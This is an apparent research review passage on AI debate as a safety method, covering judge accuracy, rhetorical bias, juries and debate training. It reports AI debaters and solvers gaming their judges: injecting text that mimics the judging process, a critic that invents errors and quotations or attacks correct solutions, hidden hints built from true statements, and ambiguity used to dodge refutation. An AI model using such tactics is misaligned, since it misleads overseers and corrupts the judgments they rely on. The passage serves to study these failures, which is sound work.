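Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related beliefs. A further 89 people read a debate about one specific claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The 58.4% may be no better than chance, so it is unclear whether the debate changed their wider views on the subject.

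### Correcting mistakes and protecting right answers

Overall accuracy reflects both judges who correct a mistake and judges who abandon a right answer. The table shows these changes separately, using the counts from both papers. Corrections are given as a percentage of judgments that were initially wrong, and abandoned right answers as a percentage of those that were initially right.

| Experiment | Wrong at first, right at the end | Right at first, wrong at the end |
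|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Technologies, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Technologies, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both experiments, debate corrected mistakes no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage was that judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often (last column). In the COVID-19 experiment, the difference was largest for mainstream judges, who made that switch in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, the figures were about 11% and 15%.

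The results for honest and dishonest consultants explain this pattern. On COVID-19, judges who had answered wrongly switched 75% of the time when a consultant defended the truth, and judges who had answered correctly switched 51% of the time when a consultant defended a falsehood. Adding an opponent reduced these rates to 45% and 15%. Dishonest opponents therefore kept many mistaken judges from accepting the truth, but honest opponents had a larger effect, reducing switches to a falsehood by 36 percentage points compared with 30.

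Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the single adviser would be right. The COVID-19 judges ended with the correct answer in 84% of consultancies when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it did not. If the adviser had been right more than about 70% of the time, and the judges had reacted to it the same way, they would have been more accurate than they were after a debate.

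For training, though, the size of the reward for honesty matters more than the judge's average accuracy. A lone consultant convinced the judge 84% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 63% when arguing for a false one, a difference of 21 points. In a debate, the honest side won 70% of the time and the dishonest side 30%, so honesty raised a debater's chance of winning by 40 points.

Judges were harder to correct when they were more confident in their wrong answers. Among the COVID-19 judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 62% of those who were less than 40% confident and 33% of those who were at least 70% confident. A developer who needs debate to overturn confident errors should expect it to fail more often than it did on average in these experiments.

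### Whether both sides move towards the truth

Guess and Coppock found that people with opposing views usually update in the same direction when they read the same evidence. The human judges in both debate experiments fit this pattern. On COVID-19, mainstream judges gained 6.9 points of accuracy and sceptics gained 7.0. Among the 324 technology judges, accuracy rose from 65% to 70% for those whose general belief was true and from 28% to 44% for those whose general belief was false.

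The debate judges moved closer to the correct answer whichever general belief they held. This extends the earlier finding, because most studies of parallel updating gave people evidence for only one side. A debate gives people arguments for both sides, as in the 1979 Stanford study, where students reported moving apart.

The evidence is weaker for each belief group than for all the judges together. In the technology experiment, no belief group's gain was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Judges who began with more wrong answers also had more room to improve.

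Judges who started with a false general belief moved in the right direction, but they still ruled for the honest debater only 44% of the time. If all judges were like them, and a win scored 1 and a loss −1, an honest debater would average −0.12 per debate. Training would then reward lying about the subjects on which people are already mistaken.

### Panels of human judges

If individual judges are right slightly more often than not, a majority vote should do better. Suppose three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right with probability

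3*p*² − 2*p*³

This gives 63% at *p* = 0.586, the accuracy of the 324 technology judges after a debate. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate, and observed a correct majority in 62.5% of panels. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, so that one very confident judge could outvote two hesitant ones, the figure rose to 65.3%.

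The researchers formed these panels after the experiment, in the analysis, by grouping people who had taken part in the other conditions, so the results are not independent evidence that debate works. The results under the two voting rules differ by two panels out of 72.

Voting also makes the effect of debate look larger. Before the debate, panels were right 43.1% of the time, so debate improved accuracy by 19 points for panels but 13 points for their individual members. The formula predicts this, because voting raises accuracy that is already above 50% and lowers accuracy that is below it. For the same reason, voting does not correct a mistake that judges share. After the debate, 83% of panels were right where most members held the true general belief, compared with 42% where most held the false one.

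Discussion did not add to the accuracy people had gained from the debate. After reading it, 127 participants talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Consultancy raised confidence more, from 57% to 73%, also without improving accuracy. In a mixed version, 105 people each talked with two models that argued opposite sides. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

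On this evidence, a developer who wants several human judges would do better to collect separate verdicts and count them. Judges' confidence is most useful before any discussion. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% of the time for all readers.

### Model judges with borrowed beliefs

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with models that are given human beliefs. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 opinions of each of their human judges. These simulated judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without these profiles was right after 69.8% of debates, and the human judges after 70.1%.

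The imitations were more accurate than the people, but after debates they gave the same answer as the human judge 66% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary GPT-4o. If the imitations and the people had made unrelated mistakes, they would still have agreed about 61% of the time. An experiment with such judges may therefore miss the errors that a real sceptic would make. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) similarly warns that model judges, including its own, may not reproduce human judgment where prior beliefs matter most.

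Carro and colleagues instead told their model judges to hold either the true or the false general belief about a technology. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | Told the true belief | Told the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
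| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

The last three models followed the human pattern, though one did so only weakly. GPT-5.2 did the opposite. The same debates made it more accurate when it held the true belief and less accurate when it held the false one. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a smaller split that could be due to chance, but the split was larger when the final question was about a related claim.

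This does not show that the models engaged in motivated reasoning. The instructions told them to answer "authentically from this perspective", but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may simply have been playing its assigned role, whereas people who believe that supersonic aircraft never existed are not following such an instruction.

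Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of the smaller models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B or Qwen2.5 7B under any set of instructions. With no assigned belief, Llama and Gemma tended to favor the argument that came first in the transcript. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for the first or second argument.

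### Panels of models

Juries, which theorists have proposed as a defence against judge hacking, offer little protection when they are made of copies of one model. Carro and colleagues built panels of three from Claude Sonnet 4, giving two members one general belief and the third the opposite one. After reading a debate, the panel discussed it for three rounds. Members whose answer was in the minority changed it 25% of the time, compared with 8% for members in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% and 5%.

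Minority members did not seem any more likely to keep their answers when they were right. Without forced agreement, those who had been told the true belief gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while those told the false belief adopted the correct answer 18% of the time. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign of the advantage for truth that debate depends on. Forced agreement lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from panels with a majority told the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%, partly because the researchers counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer.

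Mixed panels helped, but making panels larger did not. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven drawn from five models, while accuracy fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven Claude copies. Members of the mixed panels also had invented demographic profiles, so the variety of models may not fully explain the improvement.

*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar limit for small models that judge whether an answer is correct. Its best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and its best single judge 89.55%. Discussion between models never beat the strongest member working alone. The paper explains the weak effect of voting with a formula for how much a panel's error rate varies. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance is

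ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

Averaging three judges whose errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to a third of a single judge's. At ρ = 0.8 the variance is still 87% of a single judge's, and at ρ = 1 the extra judges don't reduce it at all. The strongest judges in *SLMJury* shared most of their mistakes, so a second or third judge added little.

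## Can rhetoric alone change the verdict in an AI debate?

Rhetoric can change some verdicts even when the evidence stays almost the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rewrote one side's speeches in AI debates to exploit known biases in human judgement, and verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. These debates were plain text, so the wording was not mixed with a speaker's appearance and audience reactions, as it is on television.

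### Debates about detective stories

Researchers at Brown University used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. To make the false accusation plausible, the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious.

In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. The debaters could interpret such clues but not invent any. Judges read the debate but not the story.

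Each side made three speeches: a description of events, an accusation and a rebuttal. The researchers rewrote the accusation and rebuttal of one side using one of four devices:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one early fact and measures everything else against it.
- **Fallacies:** the debater uses a faulty form of reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
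- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language, for example calling a witness's mistake about the time "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- **Length:** the debater adds another supporting reason, with its own facts and explanation.

Each of the four stories had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, with two versions of each of the four devices on each side, for a total of 68 debates. The researchers analysed the verdicts of 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they identified the culprit.

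### Separating influence from correctness

The researchers rewrote the honest side's speeches as well as the liar's so that they could distinguish two reasons a device might lower judges' accuracy. It might attract judges to the liar, or it might make the debate harder to follow, so that more of them guess. Only a device that attracts judges would make them more accurate when the honest side uses it.

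The published totals imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the honest side used a rhetorical device and about 43% when the dishonest side did. The shift of 8.6 points is half of that gap. The honest debater's average reward would be about 0.20 per debate in the first case and −0.14 in the second, so it would be positive only when the honest side used the device.

Averaged over both sides, accuracy was about 51%, the same as in the unaltered debates, so an experiment that measured only overall accuracy would have found no effect. Judges also did no better than chance when nobody used a rhetorical device, which is discouraging.

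The 95% confidence interval for the pooled shift is 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the effect is unlikely to be chance but could be small. Estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant, because fewer than 80 people judged each device, and the results don't show which device works best.

### What the shift includes

The length device is more than rhetoric, because it adds a reason that a judge who has not read the story can reasonably give weight to. Leaving it out changes the result little. The other three devices still average 7.8 points, with a margin of error of roughly 6. A cleaner test would hold the information fixed. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing decisions based on a model's own wording with decisions based on a neutral restatement of the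 same claims.

When the researchers added a rhetorical device to one debater's speeches, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody told the judge that the jargon added nothing or that a third explanation was possible. In a real AI debate, the opponent would have a strong incentive to point this out. The experiment therefore leaves out rebuttal, the main protection that debate is supposed to offer, and may overstate the danger of rhetoric.

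The researchers also screened the speeches. Six language models judged every debate, and the researchers kept a rewritten version only if at least one model switched towards the side using the device and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from selected speeches, and ordinary jargon or padding might have less effect. But a debater rewarded for winning would also keep whatever works. Liu and colleagues told the models which devices to use, so their experiment does not show whether models would learn to use them through training.

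Choosing a plausible suspect kept the cases close, and verdicts are easiest to change in close cases. In the researchers' statistical model, a rhetorical device multiplies the odds of a verdict for its side by about 1.44. Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time. If the same factor applied there, their accuracy would fall only to about 84% when the liar used a device. The accuracy of a judge who is normally right 60% of the time would fall to 51%.

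The average also hides an uneven pattern:

| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker used a device | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker used a device | 149 | 50% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between the last two rows. Compared with the unaltered debates, a device gained the second speaker 21 points and the first speaker none. The researchers assumed in their model that devices help both speakers equally. The model's prediction for the top row is 61%, but the observed figure was 71%. With so few judges of unaltered debates, that gap is on the edge of what chance would produce. The pooled result is good evidence that devices have some influence, but 8.6 points may be a poor estimate of the effect for either speaker.

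### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any rhetorical device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

But the honest side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may simply have been easier. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in those stories, and 51% and 29% in the others.

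Two details in the paper suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Readers of the mystery website, who had the full stories, found the missing quarterback and stolen trophy mysteries about equally easy. Yet judges of the debates were right 72% of the time about the quarterback, where the honest side spoke first, and 51% about the trophy, where it spoke second. The six model judges also chose the first speaker in only 9 of their 24 verdicts (38%) on the unaltered debates, compared with 71% for people. If the first speakers had had the stronger cases, the models should have tended to choose them too. But this evidence comes from only four stories, and running each one in both orders would show much more clearly whether speaking order affects the verdict.

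In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared simultaneous debates, in which both sides write before seeing the other's speech, with sequential debates, in which the second debater can answer the first within the same round and has the last word. In sequential debates, the model judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second debater in nearly all pairings of models.

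Another possible cause of that advantage is how the positions were chosen. The first debater chose its position after reading a description of a judge whose views the researchers had invented to conflict with the debater's own beliefs. Debaters often chose the position that would suit this imaginary judge. The real judge had no such views and was told only to be objective. The first debater may therefore have chosen the weaker position and left the stronger one to its opponent.

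*When Order Matters* (2026) reports that models have more influence when they speak first in group discussions that end in a majority vote. Unlike debaters, later speakers in these discussions can adopt an earlier answer.

Developers can deal with speaking order more easily than with rhetoric, even if it remains uncertain which position has the advantage. A debater can choose to use jargon every time, but it cannot learn to exploit speaking order if developers assign the order at random. The order effect would then help the honest and the dishonest side equally often, so it would add noise to training without rewarding lies. In the detective debates, accuracy would be about 52%, halfway between the two orders.

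### Few judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased debating, which side it came from and what kind it was. In debates with a device, 55% reported biased debating, compared with 49% in debates without one. Only 30% named the right side, and 11% also identified the device.

Judges who correctly named the side using the device voted for that side less often than other judges did (48% versus 63%). Perhaps noticing the device led them to discount it. But they were asked to name the side after giving their verdict, so judges who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

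Noticing the device did not make judges more accurate either. Judges who correctly identified which side used it named the right culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. This makes sense because the honest side used the device in half of these debates, so a judge who discounts every speech that uses it will discount some that defend the truth. To improve the verdict, the judge has to ignore the wording and still weigh the evidence in the speech.

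Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and they sided with the manipulated speeches slightly more often. Discarding low-confidence verdicts raised accuracy in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, but it would not have helped here.

More hopefully, Liu and colleagues found that judges whose written explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. They suggest testing whether directing judges to such evidence would help. In the necklace story, the figures were 85% and 25%, but the carpet marks pointed to the culprit, so anyone who chose her had a reason to mention them, whatever had persuaded them. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the rest (63% against 76%). Judges who relied on physical evidence were not protected from the devices either.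 In debates with a device, 69% of them chose the side that used it.

### When only one side uses a device

Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time in plain debates and a rhetorical device is worth 8.6 points to whoever uses it. The table shows the judge's accuracy and the honest debater's average reward.

| Who uses a device | Judge accuracy | Honest debater's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 0.20 |
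| Only the dishonest debater | 51% | 0.03 |
| Only the honest debater | 69% | 0.37 |
| Both, with equal effect | 60% | 0.20 |

If only the liar uses the device, almost all of the reward for honesty disappears. Across the confidence interval around the 8.6-point shift, the judge would be right between 46% and 57% of the time, so liars might even win more often than honest debaters. The 324 people who judged debates about little-known technologies were right 58.6% of the time, and an 8.6-point shift would lower that to 50%.

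Only the last row is reassuring, but no debate in the experiment had devices on both sides. The effects would cancel only if both devices helped their users equally. If a judge is right 60% of the time, the honest side's odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If both devices multiply their user's odds by 1.44, the odds stay at 1.5. If the honest debater's device multiplies them by only 1.2, the odds fall to 1.5 × 1.2 / 1.44 = 1.25, and accuracy falls to 56%.

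Rhetoric is most likely to affect both sides equally when the debaters are equally skilled and have the same tools. In the simultaneous debates run by Carro and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time against three other models, even though every model defended both positions. Using two copies of one model removes that difference between debaters.

Fallacies are harder to equalise. A developer who wants truthful systems will not want the honest debater to defend a true answer with a false dilemma, and if only the dishonest debater uses one, the effects cannot cancel out. The honest debater would then have to point out the fallacy. This experiment doesn't show how well that works, because the opponents never tried it.

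Rhetorical devices could also reduce accuracy even when their persuasive effects cancel out. If both sides write in heavy jargon, some judges may stop following the evidence. If a fifth of all judges resort to guessing, accuracy falls from 60% to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%, though neither side gains an unfair advantage. The loss would be larger if the judges' initial accuracy were higher.

### Debaters who believe their own side

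Two copies of the same model may still differ in persuasiveness because one of them has to argue against what the model believes. To study this, Carro and colleagues asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across different wordings. All four were more persuasive in debates when they defended their own answers.

The researchers take this as support for the premise that it is hard to lie convincingly. On questions without correct answers, they define a lie as defending something the speaker does not believe. If the result also held for factual questions, it would help the honest side only when the model knew the truth. Jones and colleagues suspected the same of single advisers.

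However, the models may have won because the judge already agreed with their positions. In simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5% of the judge's verdicts on a question favored the same position, whichever models were arguing. One question was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A model that argues against the bribe will probably win however well it writes, and that position will probably also match its own view.

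GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments written by the same debater model, one for the position the debater believed and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Debaters may therefore win more often when defending their own beliefs without arguing any better for them. Human judges, or a model judge known to disagree with the debaters, would provide a stronger test.

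The models' choice of position is also a concern for AI debate. They mostly defended their own beliefs when they had no information about the judge, but often switched sides when they read that the judge leaned the other way. If debaters choose their own answers, as in the original proposal, a debater with information about the judge could start by choosing the answer the judge would like to hear.

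### Steering a judge with true statements

A debater can influence a judge without lying or changing the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The honest debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge also forms a view on who is to blame, which was not the question under debate.

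The mathematical argument uses a protocol in which one debater works through a long computation step by step. At each step, it states the probability that the next result will be a 1, and the protocol draws a 0 or a 1 with that probability. The opponent can challenge a stated probability, and the judge checks it by sampling. Because samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small errors.

Suppose the true probability is always 50% and the judge accepts errors of up to two points. The debater says 51% to hint that maintenance was neglected and 49% to hint the opposite. After 100 steps, the expected number of ones is 51 or 49, but chance typically moves the count by about 5, so a reader can't reliably detect the hint. After 10,000 steps, the expected counts are 5,100 and 4,900, and chance typically moves them by only about 50. A reader who knows what to look for can then detect the hint, even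 though each stated probability was within the judge's accepted error.

Holland and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each statement has bias Δ and there are *T* steps, the information available to the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until the hint is fully readable. A bias below a certain size has almost no effect on the debater's chance of winning.

One proposal is to let the opponent challenge the average error over many recent steps as well as the error in a single step. Chance errors tend to cancel in an average while a steady bias does not, so a check over 100 steps can detect a bias about ten times smaller than a check of one step can. This gives the judge more work, and it catches only a bias that stays in the same direction.

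The proof concerns numbers in a transcript, so it doesn't show that a person reading ordinary arguments would pick up such a hint or be swayed by it. An experiment could test this by asking judges who reached the correct verdict about the bridge who they think was to blame. Studies that record only judge accuracy would miss this kind of influence.

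## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

In several experiments, training debaters to win made AI systems' answers or judges' verdicts more accurate. It also taught debaters to exploit the judge when the rules did not prevent it. All of these experiments used a model as the judge.

Experiments that train debaters bear on AI debate more directly than most research on audiences, which observes persuaders of roughly fixed skill. A politician brings much the same abilities to every debate, and a fact-checker does not test a thousand versions of a correction before publishing one. Training repeats the debate many times and reinforces whatever won. A typical run in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) contained about 51,000 debates and cost roughly $250. A trick that appears in one speech in a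 thousand would hardly affect the average in a survey of viewers, but training can reinforce it until the debater uses it regularly. Kovařík and Carey foresaw that a debater might discover a "bug" in the human judge.

### Choosing the most persuasive draft

Best-of-N selection imitates training cheaply. A model writes N drafts of a speech, and a second model picks the one most likely to win. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an unusually persuasive argument. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts contains it is

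1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

Selection doesn't change the model, so it can only find arguments the model already writes occasionally. Wells and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour the original model would almost never have shown, because each small change to the model makes further changes possible.

Khan and colleagues used selection to create debaters of different strengths, and measured strength by how often each one won. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but not as consultants became more persuasive. A judge who hears no evidence against a lone consultant's answer cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Skill makes a consultant better at hiding that evidence, but in a debate it also makes the opponent more likely to find it.

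*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, by Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), found a similar contrast on ten programming questions. Choosing the best of up to 20 solutions by a judge's verdict alone produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the critic's most persuasive messages brought only small gains, which could be due to chance.

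### Training through self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debater itself. They used the hidden-story design, and training had four steps:

1. A small model, Llama 3 8B, learned to imitate earlier debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. It debated a copy of itself and wrote alternative versions of a speech for the same side.
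3. For each version, the judge gave the probability that this side was right at the end of the debate.
4. Training made the model more likely to write the versions that ended with a higher probability.

Let r₀ and r₁ be the judge's probabilities after two versions. Training pushed the model to prefer the first version with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁)))

where γ sets how much a difference in the judge's opinion counts. With γ = 10, a version that leaves the judge 10 points more convinced should be preferable 73% of the time. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. Even so, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after training, far more than chance would explain. An earlier attempt at Anthropic had produced no significant improvement.

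The researchers trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Without this training, the model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. Using it as the judge in that form would have made consultancy look less effective than it can be.

Training consultants to persuade this improved judge did not make its verdicts more accurate. The researchers also tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads cases from two consultants who defend opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Most of debate's lead therefore came from letting the judge compare two cases rather than from rebuttal. But accuracy in double consultancy did not rise as the consultants became more persuasive, so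 rebuttal may matter more as debaters improve.

### A critic that keeps the judge reliable

The strongest evidence for debate training concerns reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model, instead of people, scores another model's outputs. RLAIF is prone to reward hacking, where the trained model raises its score without doing the task better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this.

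They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six votes accepted the answer, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared four conditions:

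- **Solver alone:** the judge read only the solution.
- **Debate:** the judge also read a critique.
- **Debate with reply:** the solver answered the critique before the judge voted.
- **Answer checking:** a program rewarded the solver for matching the known answer. This served as an approximate upper limit, because the other conditions used the known answers only to measure results.

To measure the judge's quality, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let *a* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and *c* the number it rejects. Let *b* be the number of wrong solutions it accepts and *d* the number it rejects. Then

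MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*))

An invented example with 75 correct and 25 wrong solutions shows why this is useful:

| | Early in training | After reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 77% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.24 |

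The solver's reward improves and the judge's accuracy falls only moderately, but the MCC drops by more than half because the judge now accepts nearly everything.

Similarly, when the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while the MCC and the share of correct solutions fell. It learned to sound authoritative and to add text made to look like part of the judging process. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

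With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. That peak was 74.7%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the solver alone (72.6%) and answer checking (77.3%). Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. On tasks without known answers, a developer could not see when accuracy had peaked, and so would not know when to stop training.

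The critic made a larger difference when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered and kept its response under fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The MCC then held up best in debates with a reply, less well in debates without one, and worst with the solver alone. With the weaker judge and a reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn, which fits earlier findings that further rounds rarely help.

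The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. During training, it learned to ignore this instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that had learned deceptive habits in training might be harder to correct.

### When the critic exploits the judge

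Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics, but their judge became less reliable. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's accuracy rose, and it ended up more accurate than a solver trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained on the known answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge began to reject many correct solutions after about 50 training steps.

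The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer version, it agreed with the solver and then attacked in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters. The researchers regard these findings as an illustration. They ran each condition once and worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic.

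A solver can improve even while the judge rejects most of its correct work, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average. Suppose half the attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The overall average score is 0.125, and correct attempts average 0.075 above it while wrong ones average 0.075 below. Under this protocol, correct solutions only have to win more often than wrong ones, whereas honesty has to win more than half the time when two debaters defend opposite answers.

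The critic's reward explains why it became dishonest. Suppose a solution is correct, and the judge would accept it in all eight votes if the critic agreed. The critic then earns nothing by agreeing, but earns 0.125 for a false objection that changes one vote. In the DeepMind study, the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems, and when the judge was weak it invented errors and quotations.

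The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. In preliminary runs without a word limit, DeepMind's critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. But a word limit may leave an honest critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

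They attribute the rest of the difference to the tasks. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems at the start, so it had less to learn about mathematics. Another possible cause is that the critic had the last word in the exchanges where judge hacking was worst. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious.

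It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a fixed critic worked no better than having none, but Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may outperform a trained one. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could keep much of the benefit of debate without teaching a model to attack correct work.

A critic that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones may still struggle to convince the judge. When DeepMind's researchers trained the critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so accurately, but when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the critic's arguments changed the judge's verdicts too little or that the verdicts were too noisy. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) identifies a related problem with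 training a model against its own verdicts, because its verdict on an answer it has been shown does not reliably track correctness.

### Juries and retrained judges

Even rare errors can make judge hacking possible. Suppose a debate can end on any one of 1,000 small claims, and the judge is consistently wrong about ten of them. The judge is 99% accurate on a claim picked at random, but a dishonest debater who can steer every debate to one of those ten always wins.

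Voudouris, Witte and Akata raise this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro and colleagues report their argument that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Diversity matters more than size. Suppose a trick fools one kind of judge 90% of the time and other kinds 20% of the time, and the judges vote independently:

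| Jury of three | Chance that the trick wins a majority |
|---|---|
| All three have the weakness | 97% |
| One has the weakness | 33% |

A debater facing the mixed jury would have a reason to search for a trick that works on at least two of its members. So juries make judge hacking harder only to the extent that their members have few weaknesses in common. This reasoning fits the experiments by Carro and colleagues, in which diversity helped panels of models and size did not. But their debaters argued for fixed statements and were not trained against the panels, so the results show how juries perform on average, not how well they would withstand a debater searching for their weaknesses.

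Developers could also retrain the judge as the debaters improve. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a design that trains the judge alongside the debaters on questions with known answers. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compared fixed and retrained judges in a new version of the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell in consultancy as the consultant grew stronger but stayed level in debate. With judges trained against the current debaters and consultants, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

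Even with the fixed judge, debate was barely better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections of pixels. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by limiting how much the other side could exploit the judge, and much less by exposing lies.

### Evasion and cross-examination

People who play the debaters can also learn to exploit the rules. In 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people, as Irving and Askell had proposed. Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by making a claim with two possible meanings, waiting for the honest debater to attack one, and then saying they had meant the other.

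The researchers responded with cross-examination, which uses the fact that a developer can copy an AI system:

1. A debater makes an ambiguous claim.
2. The opponent puts a question to a copy of that debater, saved at the moment it made the claim.
3. The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing how the debate continued.
4. If its answer conflicts with what the debater says later, the opponent shows the judge both statements.

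A liar can no longer pick whichever meaning turns out to be safer, but the judge still has to recognise the contradiction and treat it as decisive. The judge may need explicit instructions to treat it that way, since television viewers in Wintersieck's experiment did not punish candidates whose statements a fact-checker had rated half true.

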